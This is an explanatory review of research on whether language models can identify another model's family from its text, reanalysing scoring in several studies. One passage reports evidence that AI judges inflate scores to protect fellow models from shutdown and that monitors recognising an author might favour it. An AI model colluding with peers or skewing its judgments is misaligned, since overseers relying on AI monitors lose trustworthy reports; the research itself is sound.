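# Identifying a conversation partner's model family from its outputs

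## What does it mean for one model to identify another's family?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. A model family is a series of models released under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama. Families write somewhat differently, and researchers have begun to test whether one model can identify another model's family from its output.

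*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. One model summarised a news report about a driver who hit a protester in Ferguson. Two other models then read the report and the unsigned summary, and each had to pick the summary's author from a list: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral or "Cannot Identify". DeepSeek R1 picked Claude, citing stiff academic phrases such as "The document notes that". Llama 3.3 picked Llama because the summary was concise, formal and clear. The author was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so only DeepSeek R1 was right, though both models had noticed the formality. One correct answer could be luck, since a random guess among the five names is right one time in five.

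The model that has to answer is the identifier, and the model whose text it reads is the target.

### Family, tier and exact model

The model that wrote a text can be identified at three levels of detail: family, tier, and exact model. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under a shared name. A tier is a line within the family, and an exact model is one specific release. In Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude is the family, Opus is a tier that includes both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus 5.5 is an exact model. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the tiers differ mainly in price, speed, and how hard a problem they can handle, and hardly at all in the kind of work they are for.

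Researchers use these words in different ways. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) score answers for lab, "family" and model, but their "family" is a tier, such as Claude Opus. Their lab score is the closest to a score for family in the sense used here, but the match is loose because a developer can have more than one family. Google, for example, makes both Gemma and Gemini.

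An identifier can do well at one level and badly at another. Choi and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet computer code written by GPT-4o-mini, and it named the family 41% of the time and the exact model 26% of the time. For code by Claude 3.5 Haiku, another model in its own family, it named the family 42% of the time and the exact model 0% of the time. It also put Haiku in the right size band 75% of the time, but the paper's list of models has a question mark for Haiku's size, so it is unclear what counted as a right answer.

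Outputs seem to differ more between families than within them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on thousands of labelled outputs, rather than simply asking a language model to identify the source. The classifier correctly identified which of five chat models, each from a different developer, had produced an output 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

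### Where a family's habits come from

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, often by having people rate its replies and adjusting it towards the ones they prefer.

Base models can be told apart by their outputs, even though developers pretrain them on much the same web text. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral had produced a text 87.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For the post-trained versions, it was right 96.3% of the time. Post-training probably adds differences of its own, but the two groups of models were responding to different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

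*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured how often language models use em dashes. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced about 0.5 per 1,000 words, and the post-trained version produced none. GPT-4.1 produced 10.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 9.1, while a sample of published human essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg proposes that models learn to use dashes from web text in markdown, a plain-text formatting notation in which dashes mark lists and breaks, and that post-training then increases or reduces their use. The numbers are consistent with this explanation, but the before-and-after comparison covers only one small Llama model, and the role of markdown remains a conjecture.

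Evidence suggests that post-training affects a model's writing style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) estimated how post-training had shifted a model's internal activity and removed that shift while the model was writing. Detectors then scored the text as less typical of AI. This result concerns AI style in general, so it gives little evidence about what distinguishes Claude from GPT.

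Post-training also affects which values a model puts first. When a request forces a choice between values, Claude models more often show "ethical responsibility" and OpenAI's models more often favour efficiency, according to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). An identifier might therefore find clues in a model's recommendations as well as its punctuation.

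The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) discourages asides between em dashes, the "not X, but Y" construction, and words such as "genuinely". Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these instructions apply in the company's own apps but not to its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. The same model may therefore write differently in the Claude app than in another company's product, and an identifier that associates Claude with em dashes could fail to recognize it in the app. The size of this effect is uncertain, since Freeburg found that some models kept producing em dashes even after an explicit ban.

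Deployment can also make the correct answer unclear. Anthropic redirects some queries from users of its Claude Fable models to Claude Opus 5, so Opus may have written a text that a user labeled as Fable's. That label would have the wrong tier but the correct family.

### Forms of the task

In most experiments the identifier reads one finished text, but in others it holds a conversation with the target and chooses what to ask. Choi and colleagues ran conversations of one to three exchanges and forbade the identifier from asking directly for its partner's name or maker. A conversation lets the identifier look for evidence, but the quality of that evidence then depends on the questions it asks.

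Experiments also differ in whether the identifier gets a list of names. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) offered four candidates, which makes the task closed-list. Desai and colleagues used an open-answer prompt that asks for the developer, family and version as precisely as possible and suggests no answers. A list helps in ways that have little to do with recognising style, because the identifier can rule names out and can choose a name it would never have produced unaided. This matters most for targets that appeared after the identifier's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. But if the true author is missing from the list, the identifier can respond sensibly only if it has an option like "Cannot Identify".

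A narrower version of the task is to decide whether the partner belongs to the identifier's own family, which requires knowing only one style, its own. Researchers call identification in-family when the identifier and target belong to the same family, and out-of-family when they do not. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which a model must recognize itself. The model converses with a partner, chosen by coin flip, that is either another copy of itself or a different model instructed to imitate it, and must say which. If it is right with probability *p*, its advantage over guessing is *p* − 1/2. Because the game concerns the exact model, another model from the same family counts as an impostor.

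### Knowing whom one is dealing with

Interlocutor awareness, a term from Choi and colleagues, is a model's ability to infer the identity and characteristics of its conversation partner. These characteristics include the partner's model family and how capable it is.

Situational awareness, an older idea than interlocutor awareness, is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. *Taken out of context* (2023) counts a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and understands that all this applies to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia, who might know many facts about Brad Pitt without realising that they are about him. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a matter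 of degree that behavioural tests can measure, and interlocutor awareness can be understood in the same way. Neither kind of awareness implies consciousness.

A model could identify another model's family without understanding its own identity or situation, and vice versa. It might tell GPT from Gemini while being wrong about its own name, or work out that it is in a safety test without knowing whose text it is reading. A model needs both abilities to recognise text from its own family, because it has to recognise the style and also know that the style is its own.

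Telling a human from an AI is another separate skill. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave models 557 pairs of dialogues. Each pair had one dialogue between two people and one between a person and a machine. The models had to pick the all-human dialogue, but did not have to identify the machine in the other one. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%, compared with 54.6% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

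A model can be very good at telling AI text from human text and still be poor at identifying which lab's model wrote it. Desai and colleagues later found that GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 93% accuracy at judging whether a person or an AI had written the prose in a sample of 860 documents. Given AI-written texts from 11 labs without a list of candidates, it named the right lab for only 23% of them. Some drop is natural because the second question has many more possible answers.

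This matters because a model's partners, judges and monitors are increasingly other models. Anthropic, for instance, describes a set-up in which a cheaper model calls a stronger one to check its plan and evaluate its work. A judge that recognises an author might favour it. Dietrich addresses this concern for a system in which models from several developers analyse political statements, citing earlier evidence that models inflate scores to protect fellow models from shutdown. Removing names from the texts helps only to the extent that the judge cannot recognise the style. The same problem would arise with a monitor that reads another model's work for signs of misconduct. Even a cruder belief, about whether the partner is human, can change a model's behaviour. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) describes models disclosing more personal data when they think their partner is a software agent than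 when they think it is a human.

### Scoring the answers

Chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing. With five equally likely names, it is 20%. If the guesser also answers "Cannot Identify" as often as it gives each name, chance level falls to one in six, or about 17%. Open-answer tests have no fixed chance level, so a fair comparison is an identifier that always names the most common family.

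Accuracy alone can mislead. Llama 3.3's answer in the Ferguson case would have counted as a success if Llama had written the summary, even though the reasons it gave would fit almost any model. To catch this, researchers put the answers in a confusion table. The table below uses invented results for an identifier that reads 100 texts from each of three families.

| True family (invented numbers) | Answer: GPT | Answer: Claude | Answer: Llama | Texts |
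|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| All answers | 200 | 80 | 20 | 300 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 90 + 60 + 20 = 170 out of 300, or 57%, well above the chance level of 33%.

Recall, read along a row, is the share of a family's texts that the identifier labels correctly. GPT's recall is 90/100, or 90%, and Llama's is 20%. Precision, read down a column, is the share of texts labeled as a family that belong to it. The identifier answered "GPT" 200 times and was right 90 times, so GPT's precision is 45%. Llama's is 20/20, or 100%. The identifier's recall is highest for GPT, but more than half of its "GPT" answers are wrong.

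The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT's F1 score is 2 × 0.45 × 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.60. Claude, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, scores 0.67, and Llama scores 0.33. An ordinary average of precision and recall would have given Llama 0.60, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. The macro F1 is the ordinary average of the three F1 scores, which is 0.53 here. A default answer, meaning a name that an identifier gives for most texts whatever they contain, leads to a low macro F1. Answering "GPT" for all 300 texts would give perfect recall for GPT but a macro F1 of only 0.17.

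Precision also depends on the mix of texts. If the table had twice as many Llama texts and the identifier labeled each family's texts at the same rates, it would label 270 texts "GPT", and GPT's precision would fall to 33%.

F1 should be reported with precision and recall because classifiers can get similar F1 scores while making different errors. Dietrich had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort 900 political analyses among four families without any examples, and its macro F1 was 0.705. Its F1 scores for GPT (0.588) and Mistral (0.589) were almost equal, but its recall was 62% for GPT and 44% for Mistral, which implies a precision of roughly 56% for GPT and 91% for Mistral. It missed more than half of Mistral's texts, but its "Mistral" answers were nearly always right, while its "GPT" answers were right only slightly more often than they were wrong.

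## What did the first systematic test find?

The Ferguson summary comes from a much larger experiment, which Choi and colleagues released in June 2025 and presented that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They describe it as the first systematic evaluation of interlocutor awareness. Some earlier researchers had tested whether a model recognises its own text, and Choi and colleagues extended the question to texts from other families. They conclude in their abstract that models "reliably identify same-family peers" and certain prominent families, such as GPT and Claude. The detailed results support the claim about same-family peers for only some families and give little support to the claim about GPT and Claude.

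### The set-up

Choi and colleagues used nine models from five families: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1, and Mistral 7B. They counted o4-mini as a GPT model. Each model served as both target and identifier, which makes 81 pairings, including each model with itself.

The targets went first. Each answered 100 questions from each of six public datasets:

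| Dataset | What the target had to do | What the identifier had to attend to |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve hard competition mathematics problems | Reasoning |
| HumanEval | Complete short Python functions | Reasoning |
| XSum | Summarise news articles | Linguistic style |
| UltraChat | Reply to chat messages | Linguistic style |
| Election Questions | Answer questions about elections | Alignment preferences |
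| Value Kaleidoscope | Judge moral situations, given lists of values, rights and duties | Alignment preferences |

Each identifier then received a question and one reply to it, without the target's name, and chose from the same six options as in the Ferguson example. One option, "Cannot Identify", was meant to discourage random guesses. The identifiers received no labelled examples of any family's writing, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

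Each prompt listed features for the identifier to consider and others to ignore. For mathematics, the features to consider included how the solution broke down the problem, its rigor and whether it checked intermediate steps. For summaries, they included sentence structure, vocabulary and tone. "Alignment preferences" covered things like whether a reply took sides on a controversial topic, or which values it prioritized. The mathematics prompt excluded formatting, and the two prompts on alignment preferences excluded writing style.

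These instructions may have made the task harder. If a family lays out its solutions in a distinctive way, an identifier that followed the mathematics prompt had to ignore that clue. The instructions also make it hard to compare datasets, since no identifier judged a mathematics solution by its style or a summary by its values. A smaller difference is that the prompts for the first four datasets asked for a written analysis before the answer, while the prompts on elections and moral situations asked for only the answer.

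For each dataset, an identifier received 900 replies, 100 from Mistral and 200 from each of the other four families. Because of this uneven mix, an identifier that always answered "GPT" would be right 22% of the time, slightly above the 20% for blind guessing.

### Own family and other families

Choi and colleagues mainly report F1 scores, averaged over the models in each family. These are the scores for mathematics:

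| Identifier's family | GPT texts | Claude texts | DeepSeek texts | Llama texts | Mistral texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Llama | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The GPT models scored 0.37 for their own family's solutions and almost zero for other families', and the Llama models did much the same. Choi and colleagues conclude that identifiers are consistently best at spotting their own family, which holds for GPT and Llama on all six datasets, Claude on five, Mistral on three and DeepSeek on none. The DeepSeek models always scored higher for GPT or Claude than for DeepSeek. Even GPT's 0.37 is hard to interpret as recognition, since answering "GPT" for all 900 solutions would score 0.36.

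The paper's appendix also gives the accuracy of every identifier on every target, which is easier to interpret. The figures below are averages over the six datasets.

| Family | Accuracy of its identifiers on their own family | Accuracy of its identifiers on other families | Accuracy of other families' identifiers on its texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude | 65% | 11% | 11% |
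| DeepSeek | 12% | 24% | 1% |
| Llama | 88% | 3% | 1% |
| Mistral | 32% | 2% | 3% |

In-family accuracy averages 62% and out-of-family accuracy 9%. Across all pairings, accuracy is 20%, the same as blind guessing. Mistral 7B lowers the average, but excluding it as an identifier raises the figure only to 22%, which an identifier would get by always answering "GPT" regardless of the text.

Some individual results were much better. On code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the right family 37% of the time, the best score of any identifier on any dataset. It correctly identified the family of 88% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's programs, 82% of its own, 79% of GPT-4o-mini's, 46% of o4-mini's and 33% of Mistral's. Sonnet could not have produced this pattern by naming the same family every time, because high accuracy on Claude's code would then mean low accuracy on GPT's. But it correctly identified at most 2% of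 any Llama model's programs and none of DeepSeek's.

The identifiers probably didn't use all the evidence in the texts, since a classifier trained by Sun and colleagues did far better on chat models of about the same age. However, that classifier learned from labelled examples and could use formatting.

Mistral 7B correctly identified about 12% of its own summaries and at most 3% of any other model's, which is worse than guessing. It probably often chose "Cannot Identify" or gave an answer that didn't fit the required format. The F1 scores also suggest this. On code, Mistral named itself for only 6% of its own programs, so its F1 score should be no higher than about 0.11, even if it never gave its own name to another model's code, but the reported score is 0.16. The F1 calculation may leave out replies in which Mistral named no model, which would explain the higher score, but Choi and colleagues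 do not explain the discrepancy or report how often any identifier chose "Cannot Identify".

### Which outsiders were recognised, and by whom

The claim that prominent families are easier to spot is based on the last column of the accuracy table. Identifiers from other families correctly identified 25% of GPT's texts and 11% of Claude's, compared with 1% to 3% for the remaining families. Those two rates are clearly the highest, but both are too low to justify the word "reliably." About half of these identifiers' correct "Claude" answers came from one dataset, the moral situations.

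Choi and colleagues suggest that GPT's texts are identified most accurately because GPT's outputs are common in other models' training data. Identifiers were also right more often about targets released before their own knowledge cutoff (34%) than about later ones (15%), which fits this explanation. But the same numbers could arise if identifiers often guess "GPT" when unsure, so accuracy on GPT's texts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

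DeepSeek's models were the best at naming other families, at 24% against 11% for Claude's, which came second. Choi and colleagues found the same order for reasoning, style and alignment preferences. But the DeepSeek models recognised only 12% of their own family's texts, the lowest own-family figure in the table. A model that rarely names its own family names others more often, and some of those answers will be right, so it is unclear how much of DeepSeek's lead comes from recognising style better.

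### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Choi and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker reasoner within each of three families and found that the stronger one had the higher average F1 score:

| Identifier's family | Stronger reasoner | Weaker reasoner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.020 |
| Claude | 0.181 | 0.116 | 0.065 |
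| DeepSeek | 0.160 | 0.113 | 0.047 |

These scores seem to include models identifying their own family, although the paper presents them as scores for identifying other families, with gains of 2 to 6.5 percentage points. GPT's two scores average 0.095. In the main results, the GPT models' F1 scores for the four other families average only about 0.03, but including their score for GPT itself brings the average to 0.095. The same check works for Claude and DeepSeek. Some of the gain may therefore come from models identifying their own family.

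Reasoning models have much less of an advantage in out-of-family accuracy. o4-mini was right 2.5% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 1.1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 11.7% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 11.3%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did worse than V3, with 22% against 25%. Accuracy does not penalise an identifier for giving a popular name too often, so R1 may have been more discriminating than V3 in a way that F1 captures. Still, the evidence that reasoning helps with other families' texts is weak.

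Choi and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. Stronger reasoners might notice subtler patterns, or they might know more about other models because they have later knowledge cutoffs. The DeepSeek pair is the most useful for testing these explanations because both models are listed with the same size and the same July 2024 cutoff, so a later cutoff can't explain R1's higher F1 score. A later cutoff could explain the gain in the GPT pair, since o4-mini's is eight months later than GPT-4o-mini's.

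### Shuffling the options

Language models sometimes favour a particular option in a multiple-choice question, such as the first, regardless of its content. In this test GPT was always option A and Claude option B, so a model that tended to pick A would have seemed good at recognising GPT.

To check, Choi and colleagues reran the test with four identifiers, the two GPT models and the two Claude models, and shuffled the names among the letters for each question. The F1 scores for recognizing their own family barely changed, going from 0.34 to 0.36 for the GPT models and from 0.42 to 0.41 for the Claude models. The paper describes the differences as typically below 0.03, although three of the ten are larger: the GPT models' score for Llama rose from 0.00 to 0.07, and the Claude models' scores for Llama and Mistral changed by 0.04 and 0.06.

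This is good evidence that option order did not produce the main pattern, at least for these four identifiers on code. (The control presumably covered only code, since its fixed-order scores match the code scores exactly.) But an identifier that favours one name can still pick it under any letter, so the result does not confirm genuine interlocutor awareness, though Choi and colleagues say it does.

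### Family, exact name and size

In a further test, Choi and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet Python code written by four target models, all released before Claude's knowledge cutoff, and asked it to identify the family, the exact model and the size band. Size was measured in parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and the bands were below 7 billion, 7 to 13 billion, 13 to 70 billion, and above 70 billion.

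The paper labels all the results as accuracies, but the family column is almost certainly a copy of the Claude models' F1 scores from the option-order control. Those scores were 0.42 for Claude, 0.26 for Mistral, 0.03 for Llama and 0.41 for GPT. The same four numbers appear in the column as Sonnet's accuracy in naming the family of one model from each. They can't be Sonnet's accuracies in the main experiment, because the appendix gives quite different figures for those.

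| Target | Printed as family accuracy | Sonnet's family accuracy on code in the main experiment | Exact model | Size band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42% | 88% | 0% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 33% | 13% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3% | 2% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 79% | 26% | 15% |

So Sonnet probably named Haiku's family correctly 88% of the time rather than 42%, and GPT-4o-mini's 79% of the time rather than 41%. The correction strengthens the paper's point that the family is easier to identify than the exact model. Sonnet usually attributed Haiku's code to a Claude model but never identified which one.

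The size results are much less informative. A blind guess among four bands is right 25% of the time, and Sonnet beat that only for Haiku, at 75%. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has more detailed information about its own lineage. But the paper lists no size for Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, so the right answer is uncertain for half of the targets. Mistral 7B is also hard to classify because it sits on the boundary between two bands.

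### How typical is the Ferguson summary?

Choi and colleagues use the Ferguson summary as an example of successful identification. In its explanation, DeepSeek R1 called the summary's even, report-like sentences typical of Claude and described GPT, Llama and Mistral as more varied or conversational. It also ruled out its own family, on the grounds that DeepSeek's formal writing is usually less rigid. Llama 3.3's explanation discussed only its own family.

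Choi and colleagues take the contrast to show that success depends on noticing fine stylistic fingerprints. R1's explanation is the more specific of the two, but R1 named Claude for only 19% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries, so this success was unusual. If R1 could reliably recognize Claude's style, it should have identified the others too. Llama 3.3's mistake was typical, since it never named Claude for a summary by either Claude model and named Llama for at least 99% of those by Llama models.

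R1 also cited academic phrases such as "The document notes that", but Sonnet may just have been repeating a word from its prompt, which asked it to summarise "the following document". Other models had the same prompt, and the example doesn't show whether they used the word too. In any case, R1's explanation may not describe what led it to its answer, because a model can pick a name and then find reasons for it.

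### Limits of the test

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used one core prompt for each condition, and that different wording might have changed the results. This is a serious limitation because the identifiers lean so heavily towards certain names. The option-order control changed only the order of the names, not the instructions or the list. Scores might have changed considerably if the prompt had mentioned how many families were involved or allowed identifiers to use formatting.

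They also acknowledge that 100 items per dataset is a small sample, which they chose to limit costs. With 100 items, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for an accuracy of 50% and about 6 for an accuracy of 90%. Sampling error could not explain the broad pattern, such as Llama 3.3 being right about 97% of Llama's mathematics solutions and none of GPT's. Smaller gaps, such as R1's 22% against V3's 25%, are less reliable, particularly as both identifiers read the same texts.

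The test did not include Google's Gemini, and its only Mistral model was small, with 7 billion parameters, so the Mistral results may reflect the model's size more than Mistral's style. All the identification results discussed here are for single replies. The paper also has a separate experiment with conversations and three case studies in which a model learns its partner's name.

Nobody can now repeat the whole experiment. Anthropic retired both Claude models from its own platforms on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o-mini on 14 January 2027. Researchers can still run the other five models because their developers published the weights.

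The results are best read as describing models from 2024 and early 2025. In October 2025, *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with a different set-up. Its ten models were close to chance at naming the exact model behind a text, and up to 97.7% of their answers named GPT or Claude. But by November 2026, Desai and colleagues had found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without a list to choose from.

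## Do identifiers recognise a family, or repeat a favourite answer?

An identifier that answers "GPT" every time will get every GPT text right without using any information about style. This is a problem for the main finding of Choi and colleagues, that models are good at spotting their own family, because the GPT models in their test scored almost exactly what such an identifier would score.

### What a constant answer would score

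For each dataset, an identifier read 900 texts, of which 200 came from GPT models. If it always answers "GPT", it finds all 200, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 200/900, or 2/9, and its F1 score is

F1 = 2 × (2/9) × 1 / (2/9 + 1) = 4/11 ≈ 0.36

The GPT models scored 0.37 for GPT's mathematics solutions, and Choi and colleagues use that number as their example of strong self-recognition. (The 0.36 is a calculation from the design of their experiment. They give no baseline of this kind themselves.)

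If a family wrote a share *s* of the texts, an identifier that always names that family scores 2*s*/(1 + *s*). Naming it at random for only some of the texts scores less, so this is the highest score an identifier can expect without using the text. It is 0.36 for the families with two models in the test and 0.20 for Mistral, which had one. In mathematics, no family's score for recognising itself exceeds this score by more than about 0.01.

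An F1 score below this limit doesn't prove that an identifier ignored the text, because one that rarely gives a name but is usually right when it does can also score that low.

On code, the GPT models had F1 scores of 0.34 for GPT, 0.02 for Claude, 0.01 for Mistral, and 0.00 for DeepSeek and Llama. Always answering "GPT" would score 0.36 for GPT and zero for the other four. Across the six datasets, the GPT models recognised about 90% of their own family's texts. If they recognised more than 72% on code, their F1 score of 0.34 implies a precision of at most 22%, which is GPT's share of the texts. In that case, their answer of "GPT" carried no information about who wrote the code.

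This reasoning depends on how Choi and colleagues calculated F1, and they say only that they averaged the scores over model families. This most naturally means that they scored each identifier on all 900 texts, counting "GPT" as correct for any GPT text, and then averaged the identifiers in each family. They could instead have scored each target separately, counting "GPT" as correct only for o4-mini's 100 texts, for example. An identifier that always answered "GPT" would then score 0.20, and 0.37 would be decent evidence of recognition. Scoring by family is more usual when the possible answers are families, and it would explain why the GPT row looks so much like the result of a constant answer, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

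On code, the Claude models scored 0.42 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT, while splitting their answers at random between the two would score about 0.31 for each. They also scored 0.26 for Mistral, above its limit of 0.20. So the Claude models did pick up something in the code, while the GPT models may have picked up nothing. The own-family scores alone, 0.42 for the Claude models and 0.34 for the GPT models, suggest only a modest difference in skill.

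### What shuffling the options rules out

Choi and colleagues' option-order control rules out a preference for the letter A. An identifier that always chose A would have scored 0.36 for GPT in the original order but only about 0.21 after shuffling, and the GPT models' score didn't fall. But an identifier that always chose the name "GPT" would score 0.36 in both orders, so the control can't distinguish recognition from a preference for that name.

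A better control would leave the true author off the list and see whether the identifier chooses "Cannot Identify" or its next favourite. Another would change the mix of texts. If GPT wrote half of them instead of two-ninths, and the identifier's share of "GPT" answers stayed the same, the text would be having no effect. The most useful check, which needs no new experiment, is to compare how often an identifier answers "GPT" for GPT's texts and for all other texts. Rates of 90% and 88% would mean that it had learned almost nothing from the text, while 90% and 20% would show that it was good at telling GPT's texts from the rest. Choi and colleagues' accuracy tables show how often each answer was right, but not which names the identifiers gave when they were wrong.

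### Ten models that mostly gave two names

Bai and colleagues reported which names the identifiers gave. They used ten models from eight developers: three GPT models, Claude Sonnet 4, and one each from the Gemini, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Grok families. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. All ten models then read every text and chose its author from a list of the ten exact models, which produced 10,000 answers for each length.

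The models were right 10.3% of the time for one text length and 10.9% for the other, though the paper's introduction and results section are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which length. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that ignored the text would be right 10% of the time, whichever names it favoured. This makes accuracy much more informative here than in Choi and colleagues' test.

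Bai and colleagues conclude that the results are no better than chance. Their interval for the higher figure, 9.1% to 13.0%, is about as wide as you would expect from 1,000 answers, but they had 10,000. However, those answers are not independent, because all ten models read the same texts. There may be a real advantage of about a percentage point, but that would be too small to matter in practice.

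The models named GPT or Claude in 94.0% of their answers for the shorter texts and 97.7% for the longer ones, although GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves for the shorter texts and only four for the longer ones, and Grok mostly named Claude.

The accuracy figures are for exact models, so an identifier could confuse GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and still recognise the GPT family. The distribution of answers rules this out for the six families other than GPT and Claude. These families wrote 60% of the longer texts but received 2.3% of the answers, so even if all of those answers were correct, the identifiers attributed less than 4% of these texts to the right family.

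Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a given text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged only 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost always answered "no". GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts, and Gemini claimed most of the longer ones, which probably explains why the lowest accuracy was 11.4%, barely above the 10% for always answering "yes".

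F1 scores can mislead here too. Bai and colleagues treat 0.10 as the F1 score for random guessing on this question, and note that some models beat it by answering "yes" far too often. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.18, so only a score above 0.18 suggests any recognition.

### Where the favourite answers come from

Bai and colleagues tested whether the models favour GPT and Claude as answers because they don't know the other names, or even their own. They asked each model "Who are you?" ten times. Nine of the ten models named their own family every time. GLM did so half the time and otherwise said it was Claude.

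The reasoning that some models wrote before answering suggests another explanation. Bai and colleagues examined this reasoning for GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM, and found that the models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and associated good writing with them. A model that reasons this way will attribute any well-written text to one of those families. GPT-5 once attributed a text by Gemini to Claude because the text used the construction "not merely X but Y", which GPT-5 said was common in Claude's writing. In Bai and colleagues' count of the longer texts, Gemini used "not merely" the most and Claude rarely used it.

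Like DeepSeek R1's explanation for the Ferguson summary, this reasoning is suggestive at best. Bai and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers trained their models not to claim authorship. GPT-5's reasoning in the yes-or-no task would fit that, since it leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming a text without certainty was a bad idea.

Models also repeat favourite answers when they try to identify human writers. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), all three models tested gave a few candidates' names far too often. One of them, Mixtral, concentrated its answers more with fifteen candidates than with three. Language models may default to a few names when an attribution question is too hard for them.

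### Why the two papers reached opposite conclusions

Choi and colleagues conclude that models reliably identify their own family, while Bai and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail to recognise themselves. The two studies' data are more similar than their conclusions, because Choi and colleagues also found accuracy no better than chance across all pairings. They based their positive conclusion on the pairings in which the identifier and target share a family. An identifier whose favourite answer is its own name will score very high on those pairings, whether or not it can recognise its family.

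GPT-4.1's result depends heavily on the scoring. Bai and colleagues write that it always identified itself as the author. If it gave that answer for every text, it was right 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Under Choi and colleagues' scoring, the same answers would give it an in-family accuracy of 100%. Its F1 score would be 0.46 for GPT, because GPT models wrote 30% of the texts, and zero for every other family.

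Scoring doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Choi and colleagues' Llama models nearly always named Llama, whereas most of the lesser-known models in Bai and colleagues' test never named themselves. Bai and colleagues also had identifiers choose from a list of exact models, which is harder than choosing a family such as "GPT" because an exact model's name may be missing from the identifier's training data. GPT-5, for example, sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name. Bai and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how well the models recognise families, although they say that a small preliminary test with family names went no better.

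On balance, Bai and colleagues' interpretation seems better for the models of 2025, although the Claude models' results on code are an exception.

### Claiming the better text

Researchers have disagreed for longer about the narrower question of whether a model can recognise its own text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the dispute began in 2024, when Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to tell their own outputs from those of people and other models. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, published the same year, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues asked ten models to write "security questions" and then pick out their own answers. They found no consistent self-recognition. The models instead tended to choose the answer they judged best.

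This tendency, called the quality heuristic, can look like recognition. A strong model that compares its own text with a weaker model's will usually prefer its own, claim it, and be right. In the same comparison, the weaker model will claim the stronger model's text and score below 50%, which is worse than chance.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, measured how much of the apparent recognition comes from this. They tested 21 models on summaries, open-ended conversation, safety questions and code. In the paired format, a model saw one of its own texts beside another model's and had to pick its own. In the individual format, it saw one text and had to say whether it had written it. They measured quality with ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of replies.

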